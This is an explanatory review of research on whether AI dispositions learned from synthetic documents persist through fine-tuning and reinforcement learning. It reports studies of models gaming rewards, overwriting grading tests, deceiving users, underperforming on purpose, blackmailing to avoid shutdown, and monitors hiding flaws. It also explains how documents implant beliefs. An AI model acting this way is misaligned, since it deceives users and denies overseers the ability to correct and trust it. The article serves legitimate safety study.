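# Whether dispositions learned from documents persist through later post-training

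## The stages of training and what it means for a disposition to persist

A large language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Some of that text, including news stories, research papers, novels and forum threads, describes AI systems that flatter their users, cheat on tests, resist shutdown or patiently refuse to do harm. A model trained on enough of these descriptions can begin to behave as they describe, even if its training included no sample conversations in which an AI does so. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, and a document-learned disposition is one learned from descriptions of a behaviour, without worked examples of it.

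Before releasing a model to the public, developers follow this reading with several further kinds of training, together called post-training, which turn a predictor of text into an assistant. Some people want dispositions learned from documents to survive that process. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says it aligns Claude in part by training it on synthetic documents that fit its constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, and it presumably wants the effect to last. People who worry about text on the web that is harmful, whether by design or by accident, want post-training to remove whatever dispositions that text taught. Most of the experiments on this question date from 2025 and 2026, and their results differ on how much of a disposition remains.

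### One model's training, in order

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is convenient to follow because the institute published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn largely from web crawls, with a large stock of scientific papers added. At each position in the text, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next. Over the whole corpus, this means maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁). The model generates no text at this stage. Until recently, people wrote the pretraining text, but the K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text to pretrain its own family of models.

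Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data while keeping some general text, and that is shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of its pretraining budget, weighted towards code, mathematics and question-answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for later stages. A short extra phase then gets the model used to long inputs. Experimenters who want to instil a disposition through documents often add them at about this point, because the model is still training on next-token prediction and all of post-training is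 still to come.

Pretraining produces a base model. When given a question, a base model may well answer it, or it may continue with more questions, because a list of questions is also a plausible document.

The assistant appears during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example conversations prepared in advance. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the objective as maximising the probability of the response tokens given the instruction. Either people or other language models can write the examples, and the SFT set for Olmo 3's reasoning version includes synthetic ones with long traces of step-by-step thinking.

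Preference training comes next. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one of them marked as better. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. Both answers exist before training starts, but they can come from the model itself. For example, two of the K2 Team's small models got stuck in repetitive loops, so the team built preference pairs from those outputs to stop this.

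In the earlier stages, the model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes the answers itself, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL from feedback takes its scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer or which ones fit a written set of principles. Reasoning RL uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, so it doesn't need a reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for preferring reasoning RL, since every prompt has an unambiguous check and there is no reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal. Olmo 3's final stage combines prompts that have checkable answers with prompts that don't.

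RL reshapes attempts that a model already makes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, states that "it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". It cannot penalise such an attempt either. An RL run made up of algebra problems may therefore never directly reward or punish the way a model treats a user who is fishing for compliments.

Not all developers follow Olmo 3's order. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran RL first, training five separate specialists in areas such as search and tool use. It then merged their weights into one model and finished with SFT to close the remaining gaps. Work on verifiable tasks often skips preference training. Experiments on dispositions also leave out stages, usually because of cost or scope. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), one of the larger studies, follows the Olmo 3 recipe through 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs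 but omits reasoning RL. When a paper reports that a disposition persisted through post-training, it therefore matters which stages the model went through.

### How a description becomes a behaviour

Reading about a behaviour does not obviously lead a model to adopt it. Researchers usually explain how it could by invoking out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses something it read during training to respond to a prompt that does not mention it. In-context reasoning instead uses information in the prompt.

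The standard example comes from Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on short descriptions of seven invented chatbots. They described one, Pangolin, as answering in German, but included no examples of it doing so. They then gave the model a question in English, named Pangolin as the one to answer, and counted how often the reply was in German. They ran similar tests for the other six chatbots.

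Repeating each description 300 times had almost no effect. The model scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, the score rose to 17%. That is low, and it comes from an old model and a toy task, but it is well above the baseline, and the model had seen no demonstrations of the behaviour. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions, but acting on them was much harder and improved with model size.

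For a description of AI systems to change what a model does in ordinary use, the model also has to apply the description to itself. The Pangolin test mostly skips this step because its prompt names the chatbot. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the step with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with no memory and reads in the newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Experimenters can make this step easier by naming the model in the documents, as Hu, Wright and colleagues did with Claude in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*.

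### How researchers make the documents

Researchers generate documents for these experiments because waiting for suitable text to appear on the web would be slow. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, start with a "universe context", a detailed description of an invented world in which some claim is true, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They extract a list of key facts from this description. For each fact, a language model proposes kinds of document that might mention it, then specific ideas for documents of each kind, and then writes the full texts. Finally, every text is criticised and rewritten. Wang and colleagues first reported that this revision greatly strengthened the effect of training on the documents, but later found that a bug had made their unrevised documents unusually poor. With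 the bug fixed, the benefit is modest.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the method to make a model put a particular marker into its outputs. It starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, which makes 33,000 ideas. Each idea becomes between one and ten documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared documents of this kind with simple paraphrases of the universe context and found that diversity was a key factor in how widely the model applied the claim. This fits the failure of the 300 identical sentences about Pangolin.

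Slocum and colleagues also mix 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary ones. They put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document and don't train the model to predict the marker. Without these two measures, the model tends to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions. Even so, half the documents contain the same idea, a higher share than any ordinary web crawl would have, so results from this method are better evidence of what documents can do than of what stray web text does.

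### Knowledge, endorsement and action

Suppose a model is trained on documents describing AI assistants that exaggerate their results when nobody is checking. The model might gain knowledge of this behavior and be able to report, when asked, that AI assistants are known for it. It might endorse the behavior, agreeing that it does the same or that there is nothing wrong with it. Or it might act this way, exaggerating its results when given a spreadsheet to work on unsupervised. Only action amounts to a disposition.

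The tests in the literature cover all of these, though not always under those names. Wang and colleagues use multiple-choice questions about the implanted claim, which mostly test knowledge. They also show the model the true and false versions together and ask which is more likely, which is a fair test of endorsement. Slocum and colleagues add practical tasks. In one, they teach a model the wrong baking temperature, then ask it to write code for a smart oven and check the temperature in the code.

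Different tests of the same model can give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the cube law to solve a physics problem but picked the square law when shown both and asked which was real. Jose and Stastny (2026) found the reverse in *Shallow Beliefs*, where a model endorsed a claim across a broad set of tests and then generalised against it after RL. Questionnaires are therefore weak evidence for or against a disposition, yet they make up a good part of the published evidence.

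A belief that holds up under argument may not hold up under further training. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims, except the most absurd, survived when a second model argued against them over several turns. But they implanted the claims in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had already been through post-training, and these tests measured resistance to argument, not to another round of training.

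### Putting a number on persistence

Measuring persistence means comparing how often the document-trained model shows the behaviour before and after post-training. It also requires a control model that gets the same later training without the documents under test, because post-training changes the behaviour of every model, including one that never saw the documents. Berglund and colleagues trained their control on the same data with the Pangolin descriptions removed. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which studies whether one can tell that a model was trained on a given text, extends this design by putting a treated model and a control through SFT, DPO and two rounds of reasoning RL with the same settings. Ideally, the control is also trained on an equal amount of unrelated text in place of the documents, since extra training of any kind can shift a model's behaviour.

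Retention is then the gap between the two models after post-training, divided by the gap before it:

retention = (document-trained after − control after) ÷ (document-trained before − control before)

In an invented example, the document-trained model exaggerates its results in 40% of tasks before post-training, and the control does so in 10%. After post-training, the rates are 14% and 8%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 6, so retention is 6/30, or 20%. Someone without a control would calculate 14/40, or 35%, and attribute to the documents a good deal of exaggeration that the control also shows.

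The figure is easy to distort. Many of the behaviours that matter most are rare, and post-training tends to push them towards zero in every model. Once both models are at zero, the test can't detect any effect the documents had. In the study by Hu and colleagues, for instance, even the document-trained model tried to tamper with a grading test in fewer than one in a thousand answers. Small gaps also make the retention figure unreliable. If the gap is 3 points before post-training and 2 after, retention is 67%, but an error of one point in each gap could put it anywhere from 25% to 150%.

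Changing the prompt between measurements causes a subtler problem. A base model doesn't reliably answer a plain request, so experimenters often put a few sample exchanges before the question, then drop them once the model is an assistant. The gaps before and after post-training then come from different tests, and some of the apparent loss or gain may be due to the change in prompt. One remedy, which Hu and colleagues used for part of their work, is to train the models briefly on answer format alone before the first measurement.

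The baseline also affects how to interpret retention. Suppose post-training reduces the rate of misbehavior from 10% to 1% in the control and from 40% to 4% in the document-trained model. Retention is 3/30, or 10%, yet the document-trained model is still four times as likely to misbehave as the control, as it was before post-training. A company that counts incidents will care about the 3-point difference, while someone asking whether the documents had a lasting effect on the model may care more about the fourfold ratio. Retention can therefore mislead unless it is reported with all four underlying rates.

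### Expressed, suppressed or erased

After post-training, a disposition is still expressed if ordinary tests show a gap between the document-trained model and the control. It is suppressed if those tests no longer show the gap but further training or a different context can reopen it. That context may be as narrow as a trigger, a specific input that is the only one on which a planted behaviour appears. The disposition is erased if the gap has closed and nothing reopens it.

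A disposition has been erased only if no attempt could bring it back, so in practice an experimenter can only report that certain attempts failed. One reasonable attempt is to give the document-trained model and the control the same further training, for example in a setting that rewards the behaviour, and see whether the document-trained model learns the behaviour faster or more strongly. Hu and colleagues saw an apparently vanished effect return in this way. The control matters as much here as before, because nearly any model will learn to misbehave if training rewards misbehaviour for long enough.

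Retention cannot distinguish between the last two outcomes. In the case with 20% retention, 24 of the original 30 points no longer appear in the test results. Post-training may have removed whatever produced them, or another prompt might bring them back, but retention is 20% either way.

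## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from feedback leave behind

In January 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic reported how ordinary post-training affects a model trained on documents about its own supposed misbehaviour. They called the work preliminary and asked readers to treat it like results a colleague might show at a lab meeting. The misbehaviour was reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a model asked for a persuasive review of a phone might leave out faults that users had reported.

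### Documents that describe Claude as a cheat

The researchers wrote two short lists of facts about fictional worlds and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each list into a large set of documents. In the "pro" world, Claude cares about maximising its reward above all else and cheats whenever it can. In the "anti" world, it puts the user's intentions first and never cheats. Neither set shows Claude doing a task. Both mention reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so a difference between the resulting models should come from the documents' claims about Claude, not merely from their topic.

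The pro documents totalled 149.9 million tokens and the anti documents 92.3 million, because the researchers had added three facts to the pro list to strengthen the link between wanting reward and cheating to get it. They trained for three epochs (passes through the whole set), so the pro model processed about 450 million tokens in one block at the end of its pretraining. Hu and colleagues call this volume a key limitation. The imbalance between the two sets probably mattered little, since most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens.

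The researchers first tested the models before any post-training. Each task gave the model some files and a request worded to tempt it, and a second model checked the answer against a description of what cheating on that task would look like. The model could think in a scratchpad, which it was told no overseer would read. In the largest model of an internal series, the pro documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the anti documents lowered it to 3.5%. In a base version of Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the pro documents and fell to 2.9% with the anti documents. The pro documents produced no increase in one of the other sizes of model in the series, and the researchers don't know why.

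The starting rate of 4% or 5% isn't all cheating, because an honest model could fail some of the looser criteria, such as whether an art description used pretentious language. Explicit reasoning in the scratchpads about how to maximise reward is a clearer signal. After the pro documents, it rose from 0.5% to 7.3% of responses in the largest model, and larger models showed bigger increases. The anti documents also raised it, to 2.2%. Some of them explain that doing what the user wants is the best way to earn reward, and the model seems to have learned the interest in reward along with the advice.

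For their baseline, Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models RL on answer format alone. In this baseline, the pro documents increased every bad behaviour the team measured, including deception and political sycophancy, where the model shifts its answer to a political question towards the views the user has just expressed. The anti documents reduced reward hacking and sycophancy.

The most serious behaviour, replacing the grading test with one that always passes, was also the rarest. The researchers gave the models simple programming problems and the code that would grade their solutions. The grading code had a flaw that let a submission replace the test. The pro model attempted this in 0.09% of answers, compared with 0.02% for the control and 0.01% for the anti model. Only the pro model succeeded, in 0.03% of answers.

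### What each kind of training removed

The same Haiku models then went through more realistic post-training. Some were trained with a variant of SFT, and others with a variant of RL from feedback that used a preference model favouring helpful, honest and harmless answers. The RL started from the pretrained models, without SFT, to isolate its effect.

| Behaviour | After SFT | After RL from feedback |
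|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the grading test | None detectable | None detectable |
| Deception | No increase | No increase, except 1.5% against 0.1% in the variant with an open scratchpad |
| Reward hacking, pro documents | Slight increase, possibly noise | Slight increase, possibly noise |
| Reward hacking, anti documents | No effect | Still below the control |
| Reasoning about reward | Effect under 1% | Effect under 1% with a hidden scratchpad, larger otherwise |
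| Political sycophancy | No effect after Anthropic's production data; some after other variants | Some effect, with no clear pattern |

The worst behaviours disappeared and some of the mild ones remained, though much weaker than after the format-only RL. This is roughly what one would hope for from post-training. However, test overwriting was so rare to begin with that any remaining effect would have been hard to detect, while sycophancy and exaggeration are common enough for a small shift to show up.

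Document training also made the models somewhat less capable. After RL, they received lower scores from the preference model and wrote fewer working Python functions. A weaker model might produce more answers that look like cheating, but that can't explain all the results, because the same kind of training on documents against reward hacking reduced it.

Hu and colleagues think the likely reason RL removed less than SFT is that SFT trains the model on answers it didn't write, which show no trace of the documents, while RL trains it only on its own answers. If a document-trained model flatters the user a little more than the control does, and the preference model doesn't penalize this, RL doesn't train it to stop. They did not test this explanation.

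Hu and colleagues also tested SFT and RL only separately. Developers usually apply both, and they expect that using the two in sequence would remove more than either did alone.

### Whether reinforcement learning really removes less

An independent test on a very different disposition gave the same ordering. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on a few thousand synthetic reports and policy papers describing how AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for non-human creatures. The documents contain no instructions to care about animals. The researchers then asked the model 26 open-ended questions on subjects such as farming and urban planning, and another language model scored the answers for how well they considered the animals involved.

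SFT on general instructions unrelated to animals greatly reduced the scores, but RL from AI feedback did not. The reward model judged only general helpfulness and quality, so concern for animals probably had little effect on the reward. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also tried RL after SFT, and the result was no different from SFT alone. This was a small test of the sequence that Hu and colleagues left out, and the additional loss they expected did not appear.

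A separate comparison in the same paper shows how quickly SFT lowered a document-trained model's score. One model had read the animal documents, and another had trained on questions and answers expressing the same concern for animals. Before any further training, the document-trained model scored 76.8% and the other 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of general instruction training the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that was no longer significant. The scores converged partly because the comparison model gained 11 points from training on data unrelated to animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that this gain has to do with differences in how the two sets of examples were structured. Since the comparison model had also learned to care about animals, these numbers don't measure how much of the documents' effect was retained. But the document-trained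 model's loss of about 29 points in the first 2,500 examples is large for so little training.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their documents described dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships by following a charter, even when another crew would be cheaper. Later training taught the model the dispatching job using only cases where the charter and the profit motive lead to the same choice, and the test used cases where they conflict. When the later training was SFT, reading about the charter raised the model's rate of following it, with an uplift of 34% over the control. When it was RL without written reasoning, the uplift was 8%, and all the models ended up choosing profit in a small majority of cases.

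This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL preserves what a model already does, because the effect of the documents shrank even though the reward did not favour profit over the charter. One relevant difference is that Baines and colleagues used the later training to teach the same task on which they measured the disposition. The RL in the other two studies rewarded generally good answers, and the behaviours the documents had taught were incidental to it. It seems likely that RL from feedback preserves a disposition mostly when its rewards have little to do with that disposition, and that one cannot say in general whether RL or supervised fine-tuning removes more.

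Anthropic has since tried RL aimed at the relevant behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on reducing misconduct such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), the researchers prepared several versions of a Haiku-sized model from different starting data, then gave each one RL on tasks chosen to improve harmlessness. The versions that were better aligned at the start remained so throughout, on three separate measures, including adherence to Claude's constitution. This is some evidence that desirable dispositions can survive training directed at the same target. However, the account is second-hand, and the starting data combined constitution documents with high-quality sample transcripts, so the result can't be attributed to the documents alone.

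### Models that read about AI from the beginning

All of these experiments added documents to an already pretrained model. *Alignment Pretraining*, from the Cambridge project Geodesic Research, instead trained models from scratch for about $35,000 each. The models have 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then went through 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

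The control model was trained on unfiltered web text. For the filtered model, the team removed text about AI using a blocklist that included "HAL 9000", the names of AI companies and ordinary machine-learning terms. The blocklist flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with other web text. Two further models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

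The test had 2,671 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and podcasts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. For each question there were, on average, about 2,800 synthetic documents in which an AI facing a similar choice took the good option, and about 2,800 in which it took the bad one. In both kinds, the AI had reasons for rejecting the other option. Another 1,503 questions, written from a textbook, had no matching documents.

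Before post-training, the control chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the filtered model, 51% for the model with misaligned documents and 9% for the model with aligned documents. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, respectively. The aligned documents therefore had a large effect that carried over to new questions, while the misaligned ones had a small effect that did not.

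A model picking at random would score 50%, and both the control and the model trained on misaligned documents scored close to that. They may have had only a weak preference, or often none. Training on aligned documents gave the model a definite answer to questions it otherwise handled almost at random.

The content of the good documents also mattered. In a side experiment, the team replaced the scenario documents with fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well. The scenario documents may have taught a fairly specific lesson about what an AI does in the sort of dilemma that AI safety researchers write about.

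### How much survived

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The SFT conversations covered chat, mathematics, code and other subjects, and each model trained on them twice. By the paper's itemised list, about 110,000 of the conversations, or one in twenty, concerned safety. These came from public datasets about dangerous requests, toxic content and attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The itemised list for DPO adds up to about 260,000 preference pairs, a tenth of them about safety, but elsewhere the paper gives the total as 150,000.

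The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. The two right-hand columns differ in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation.

| Model | Before post-training | After, told "You are an AI assistant" | After, told it is also helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
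| Misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

The paper's main comparison is between the model trained on aligned documents, at 9%, and the control, at 34%, both with the longer prompt. The shorter prompt is better for measuring retention because it more closely matches the prompt used before post-training, which told the model only that it was an AI. With the shorter prompt, the gap between the two models on the article questions was 35.5 points before post-training and 28.6 points after it, so retention was 81%. It was 68% with the longer prompt and 61% with no description of the model. On the textbook questions, retention with the shorter prompt was 87%.

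Even the lowest of these is far more than Hu and colleagues found, probably because their post-training hardly affected the behavior the test measured. With the matching prompt, it lowered the control's rate by less than four points, and the model with aligned documents got slightly worse. The team attributes this to a mismatch, since the safety examples dealt with misuse by people and the test dealt with AI systems that deceive or seek power. A disposition should be expected to last if training doesn't oppose it. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about how much survives general training in chat, code and mathematics, but little about what would survive training meant to change the model's attitude to deception or power.

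There is a second reason not to make too much of the 9%. The team gave the same test to other open models, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which had never seen these documents, scored 13.6% with the shorter prompt, against 12.4% for the model trained on aligned documents. Olmo 3 is more capable and had different pretraining data and fuller post-training, so the comparison isn't clean. But it does show that a developer can reach a similar score without these documents, and that the control, at 41%, was a weak baseline.

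The team also gave the models a personality questionnaire covering traits such as Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Before post-training, the model trained on aligned documents scored lower on both traits than the control. After post-training, most of the differences between the models had disappeared. In this study, at least, the effect lasted best on questions resembling the situations in the documents.

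### Why the misaligned documents seemed to help

The model trained on misaligned documents started out slightly worse than the control and ended up clearly better. With the shorter prompt, its rate fell from 50.8% to 26.8%, while the control's fell from 44.7% to 41.0%. Retention is −233%, which only means that the effect reversed, as it did under all four prompts the team tried.

To explain this, the team cites *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Li and Chen's group trained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text with increasing amounts of text added from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output before any correction, but were easier to correct.

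Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions in its internal activity, so some concepts must share directions. A concept that appears only rarely in the training data tends to overlap with others, so suppressing it damages them as well. With more examples, the concept gets a cleaner direction of its own, and an intervention can suppress it with less damage to the others. Li and colleagues demonstrated the overlap in a tiny artificial model. In the larger models, they found that simple classifiers could identify toxic text from the internal activity more accurately when the training data had included 4chan.

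The largest benefit came from steering, which shifts the model's internal activity along the direction for toxicity as it writes. Weak steering lowered toxicity on one test, scored from 0 to 100, to 36.3 for the clean model and 16.3 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text. The two models lost almost the same amount of general language ability.

For misaligned AI, the argument would be that a model which has read many accounts of AI systems deceiving people has a clear concept of such behaviour, so post-training can push it away from that concept as a whole. One pattern in the results fits this well. The filtered model, which had read almost nothing about AI, did not improve under post-training. The control, which had read the amount of text about AI normally found on the web, improved by about four points, and the model trained on extra misaligned documents improved by 24.

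The rest of the evidence supports this explanation less well. Li and colleagues studied only toxicity, and the effect they found depended heavily on the method of correction. After SFT, the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 37.6 and the clean one 39.3, a small difference. After DPO, the scores were 27.5 and 38.9. The *Alignment Pretraining* models had both kinds of training, but the published rates are for the end of the whole process, so they don't show whether DPO accounts for most of the effect, as this explanation would suggest.

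It is also unclear what part of post-training would have changed the models' tendency to deceive. A clean concept of AI deception helps post-training only if the training examples act on that concept, and these examples concerned toxic language and dangerous requests. The models may have had a single broad concept of bad behaviour that also covered deception, but nobody has shown that they did.

Two further results don't fit easily with the idea that reading about misaligned AI makes misalignment easier to correct. When the team added the misaligned documents only near the end of base-model training, the models remained somewhat worse than the control after the same post-training. Some of the benefit should have appeared there too, unless the concept needs long exposure or an early start to form properly. The model that had the documents throughout also began to improve before post-training.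 Its rate of misaligned choices dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the proportion of misaligned documents was unchanged. The team has no explanation for this drop. Neither SFT nor DPO caused it, and whatever did may account for some of what happened later.

The finding that misaligned documents make a model better behaved may be a quirk of one training run. The paper's error bars reflect variation between eight wordings of the test prompt, because training each model several times with different random seeds would have cost too much. They don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Until someone repeats the training, the finding is interesting but too uncertain to base a training recipe on.

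### How far these results reach

The test format may have helped the documents' effect last. Every question offered two options, and the models had practiced on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions during midtraining, and on more in SFT. The team included this practice so that small models could take the test. But a disposition could continue to affect multiple-choice answers without affecting how the model carries out a long task with tools. The team acknowledges that its models are too weak for more realistic tests. OpenAI, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, notes the same gap and adds that earlier work had not tested frontier models or the reasoning training they go through.

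Among the team's own models, the control also had the strongest tendency to choose whichever option came first. The team presented every question in both orders, so this tendency doesn't favour the good or the bad answer, but it pulls the control's score towards 50%. The gap between the control and the model with aligned documents therefore looks somewhat larger than a difference in values alone would make it.

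In *Alignment Pretraining*, most of the effect outlasted two million SFT examples, but the advantage Brazilek and Tidmarsh found was gone after 5,000. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that order explains the difference, since they added documents to a model that had already had instruction training, while the other team started from base models. They did use that order when comparing documents with question-answer pairs. But SFT also greatly reduced the scores in an experiment they describe as starting from the base version of Llama, so order can't be the whole explanation.

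The quantity of documents could instead explain how much survives. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens, Hu and colleagues a few hundred million, and *Alignment Pretraining* about 5.5 billion. The amount that survived in Hu and colleagues' models also fell between the other two, but the three studies used different models, behaviours and tests. Quantity also can't be the whole explanation, because one of the Geodesic models received about a tenth as many aligned documents, in the last 1% of its base training, and still kept more than half of its advantage over the control.

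The match between the documents, the test and the later training seems to me the more promising of the two explanations, though no one has isolated its effect.

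## What reasoning reinforcement learning leaves behind

If dispositions last best when later training has little to do with them, RL on mathematics and code should leave most of them intact. But reasoning RL can be long and intensive, and it changes how the model approaches almost any question. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the effects of documents tend to fade during this stage. In May, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the effects of their documents last through RL. The experiments differ in so many ways that both reports could be right.

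### What the reward reaches

In RL from feedback, the reward model scores the whole answer, so a flattering or evasive passage can raise or lower the score. In reasoning RL, a program checks only whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. Typically the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training strengthens or weakens each one according to how its reward compares with the group's average. In simplified form, the weights move in the direction

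Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log P(answerᵢ)

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the average reward, and ∇ log P(answerᵢ) is the change in the weights that would make answer i more likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, five of them right, and earns 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.625, so relative to that average each right answer counts for +0.375 and each wrong one for −0.625. A right answer that boasts gets the same +0.375 as a modest one. Over many problems, the reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages boasting, unless boastful answers are right more or less often than modest ones.

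Some dispositions do affect whether an answer earns reward. The obvious case is a willingness to cheat on tests, which reasoning RL can reinforce when the tests are faulty. Jose and Stastny trained models with RL on coding problems whose incorrect tests made honest solutions fail. A model trained on documents that presented such cheating as acceptable learned to cheat faster than one trained without them, within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run.

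Other dispositions can change only as a side effect. The same weights serve many purposes, so training that makes a model better at proofs may also shift how it responds to a threat of shutdown. A model that has learned to reason at length will also do so before it acts in a dilemma, and that reasoning can affect what it does. The size and direction of these effects are hard to predict.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

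OpenAI started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models from 2025, and made three versions. The first trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems in difficult situations choose the good option. The second trained on the same number of documents in which they choose the bad option. The third trained on neither set. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining*. One of the good documents is the outline of a film about an AI that monitors another AI's code and chooses honesty over deception. One of the bad documents is a news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw.

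All three models then went through SFT and reasoning RL on mathematics, code and question-answering tasks that require reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have strengthened or interfered with the effect of the documents. Afterwards, the three models did about equally well on hard science questions and competitive programming, so ability is unlikely to explain differences in their behaviour.

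The researchers then gave the models three groups of tests and let them reason before answering. The first group was the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*.

The second group consisted of seven tests in chat. One measured compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Another used real, anonymized ChatGPT conversations that reliably lead models to deceive the user. In a third, the model faced replacement and had material it could use to blackmail someone.

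The third group of tests ran the models as agents. Some, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, measure how often a model secretly breaks rules or underperforms on purpose. Others are programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating.

| Tests | Good documents compared with bad documents | Both compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, from the articles behind the documents | Good documents clearly better | No-document model in between |
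| Multiple choice, from a textbook | Good documents better, by less | No-document model in between |
| Chat | Similar on all but two tests, one in each direction | As good or better on every test |
| Agentic | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

On the multiple-choice questions, the gaps between the three models were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*, and all three scored much higher. During RL, the scores of the models with good documents and with no documents stayed flat or fell slightly, while the score of the model with bad documents rose and then fell. The gaps narrowed, but the models stayed in the same order. OpenAI's opening summary is more pessimistic than these results, since it describes the effects close to the documents as tending to disappear under reasoning training.

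Outside the multiple-choice format, whether the documents were good or bad mostly stopped mattering. The model trained on good documents did better on the blackmail test, while the model trained on bad documents did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term welfare. Results on individual agentic tests were also mixed. The model trained on good documents scored best on two of them, including one on falsifying logs, and worst on a test of checking long documents. OpenAI trained each version once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

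The agentic tests showed no gap, but the documents may never have produced one for RL to remove, and retention can be measured only if they did. OpenAI describes its agentic result as a failure to generalise, so the model may never have applied stories about honest AI monitors to a long task with tools.

### Salience or direction

In the table, the difference between the two document-trained models shows the effect of what the documents claimed AI systems do, since both sets of documents describe AI systems in similar situations. The difference between those models and the model trained without documents shows the effect of training on that subject matter at all. In chat, the subject matter seemed to help and the claims made little difference.

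OpenAI tentatively suggests that either kind of document makes alignment failures more prominent among the concepts the model can use, so RL can then teach it good behaviour from fewer examples. OpenAI cites a similar argument that training on toxic text makes toxicity easier to correct.

OpenAI's RL included no safety training, so it is unclear what good behaviour the models could have learned faster. Yet scores improved during RL on every chat test except blackmail. Learning to solve mathematics and coding problems somehow made the models score better on tests of honesty and concern for people. They may have become better at thinking through consequences, or merely better at working out what a test measures.

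Some of the benefit that both sets of documents gave in chat may also come from extra training of any kind, because the model with no documents got no other text in their place. Ordinary text seems unlikely to make a model less prone to blackmail, but the experiment can't rule it out.

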